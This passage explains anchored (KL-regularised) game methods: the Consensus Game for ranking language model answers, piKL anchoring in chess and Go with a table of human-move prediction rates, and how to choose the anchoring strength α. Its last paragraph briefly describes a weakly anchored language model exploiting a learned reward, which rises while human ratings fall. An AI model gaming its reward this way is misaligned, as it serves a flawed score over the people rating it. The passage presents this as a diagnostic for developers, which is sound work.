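An anchored game can also improve a language model's answers without further training. A model can answer a question by generating an answer or by judging whether proposed answers are correct, and the two methods often disagree. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats them as two players. The generator receives a hidden instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer. The discriminator sees the generator's answer, and both players win if it correctly guesses the instruction.

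Without an anchor, the players could win every time with a useless code, for example by using false answers to signal "correct". Like the meeting game, this game has several equilibria with equal payoffs. Penalising the players for moving away from the model's original probabilities favours the code in which "correct" has its ordinary meaning. The procedure then ranks answers by the players' equilibrium policies. On several benchmarks, it enabled LLaMA-7B to outperform the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, though all three models are now long outdated.

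The result still depends on the original model. If both of the model's methods favour the same false answer, agreement will reinforce the mistake. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024) raises the related objection that the game has more than one equilibrium and the players may agree on answers that carry no information about correctness. Its alternative requires the generator to behave differently under the two instructions.

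### Choosing α

The piKL paper also has the clearest data on how much anchoring to use. For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard tree search. Its exploration setting acts like α, so higher values keep the search closer to the imitation network. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted.

| Players predicted | Imitation only | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
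| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The best setting was lower for stronger chess players, who presumably calculate more. At a setting of 0.5, prediction was worse than with imitation alone in every row. With some settings, prediction improved and the agent also won more than 90% of games against the imitation network, so over part of the range a designer doesn't have to give up human likeness to gain strength.

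An agent anchored too strongly repeats the anchor's blunders and scores barely better than the anchor. If the anchoring is too weak, the agent keeps improving against copies of itself but gets worse at predicting human moves and playing with human partners. Self-play scores don't reveal this decline, so designers should keep some human games out of training for testing.

If a language model's replies hardly change and its reward hardly rises, α is probably too high. If α is too low, the model can find replies that the learned reward overrates. The reward then keeps rising while new human ratings level off or fall, and the replies may become repetitive. Like λ, α depends on the payoff units, so it is hard to compare between projects. The KL divergence from the base model does not depend on those units, and developers can report it alongside human ratings at several values of α.
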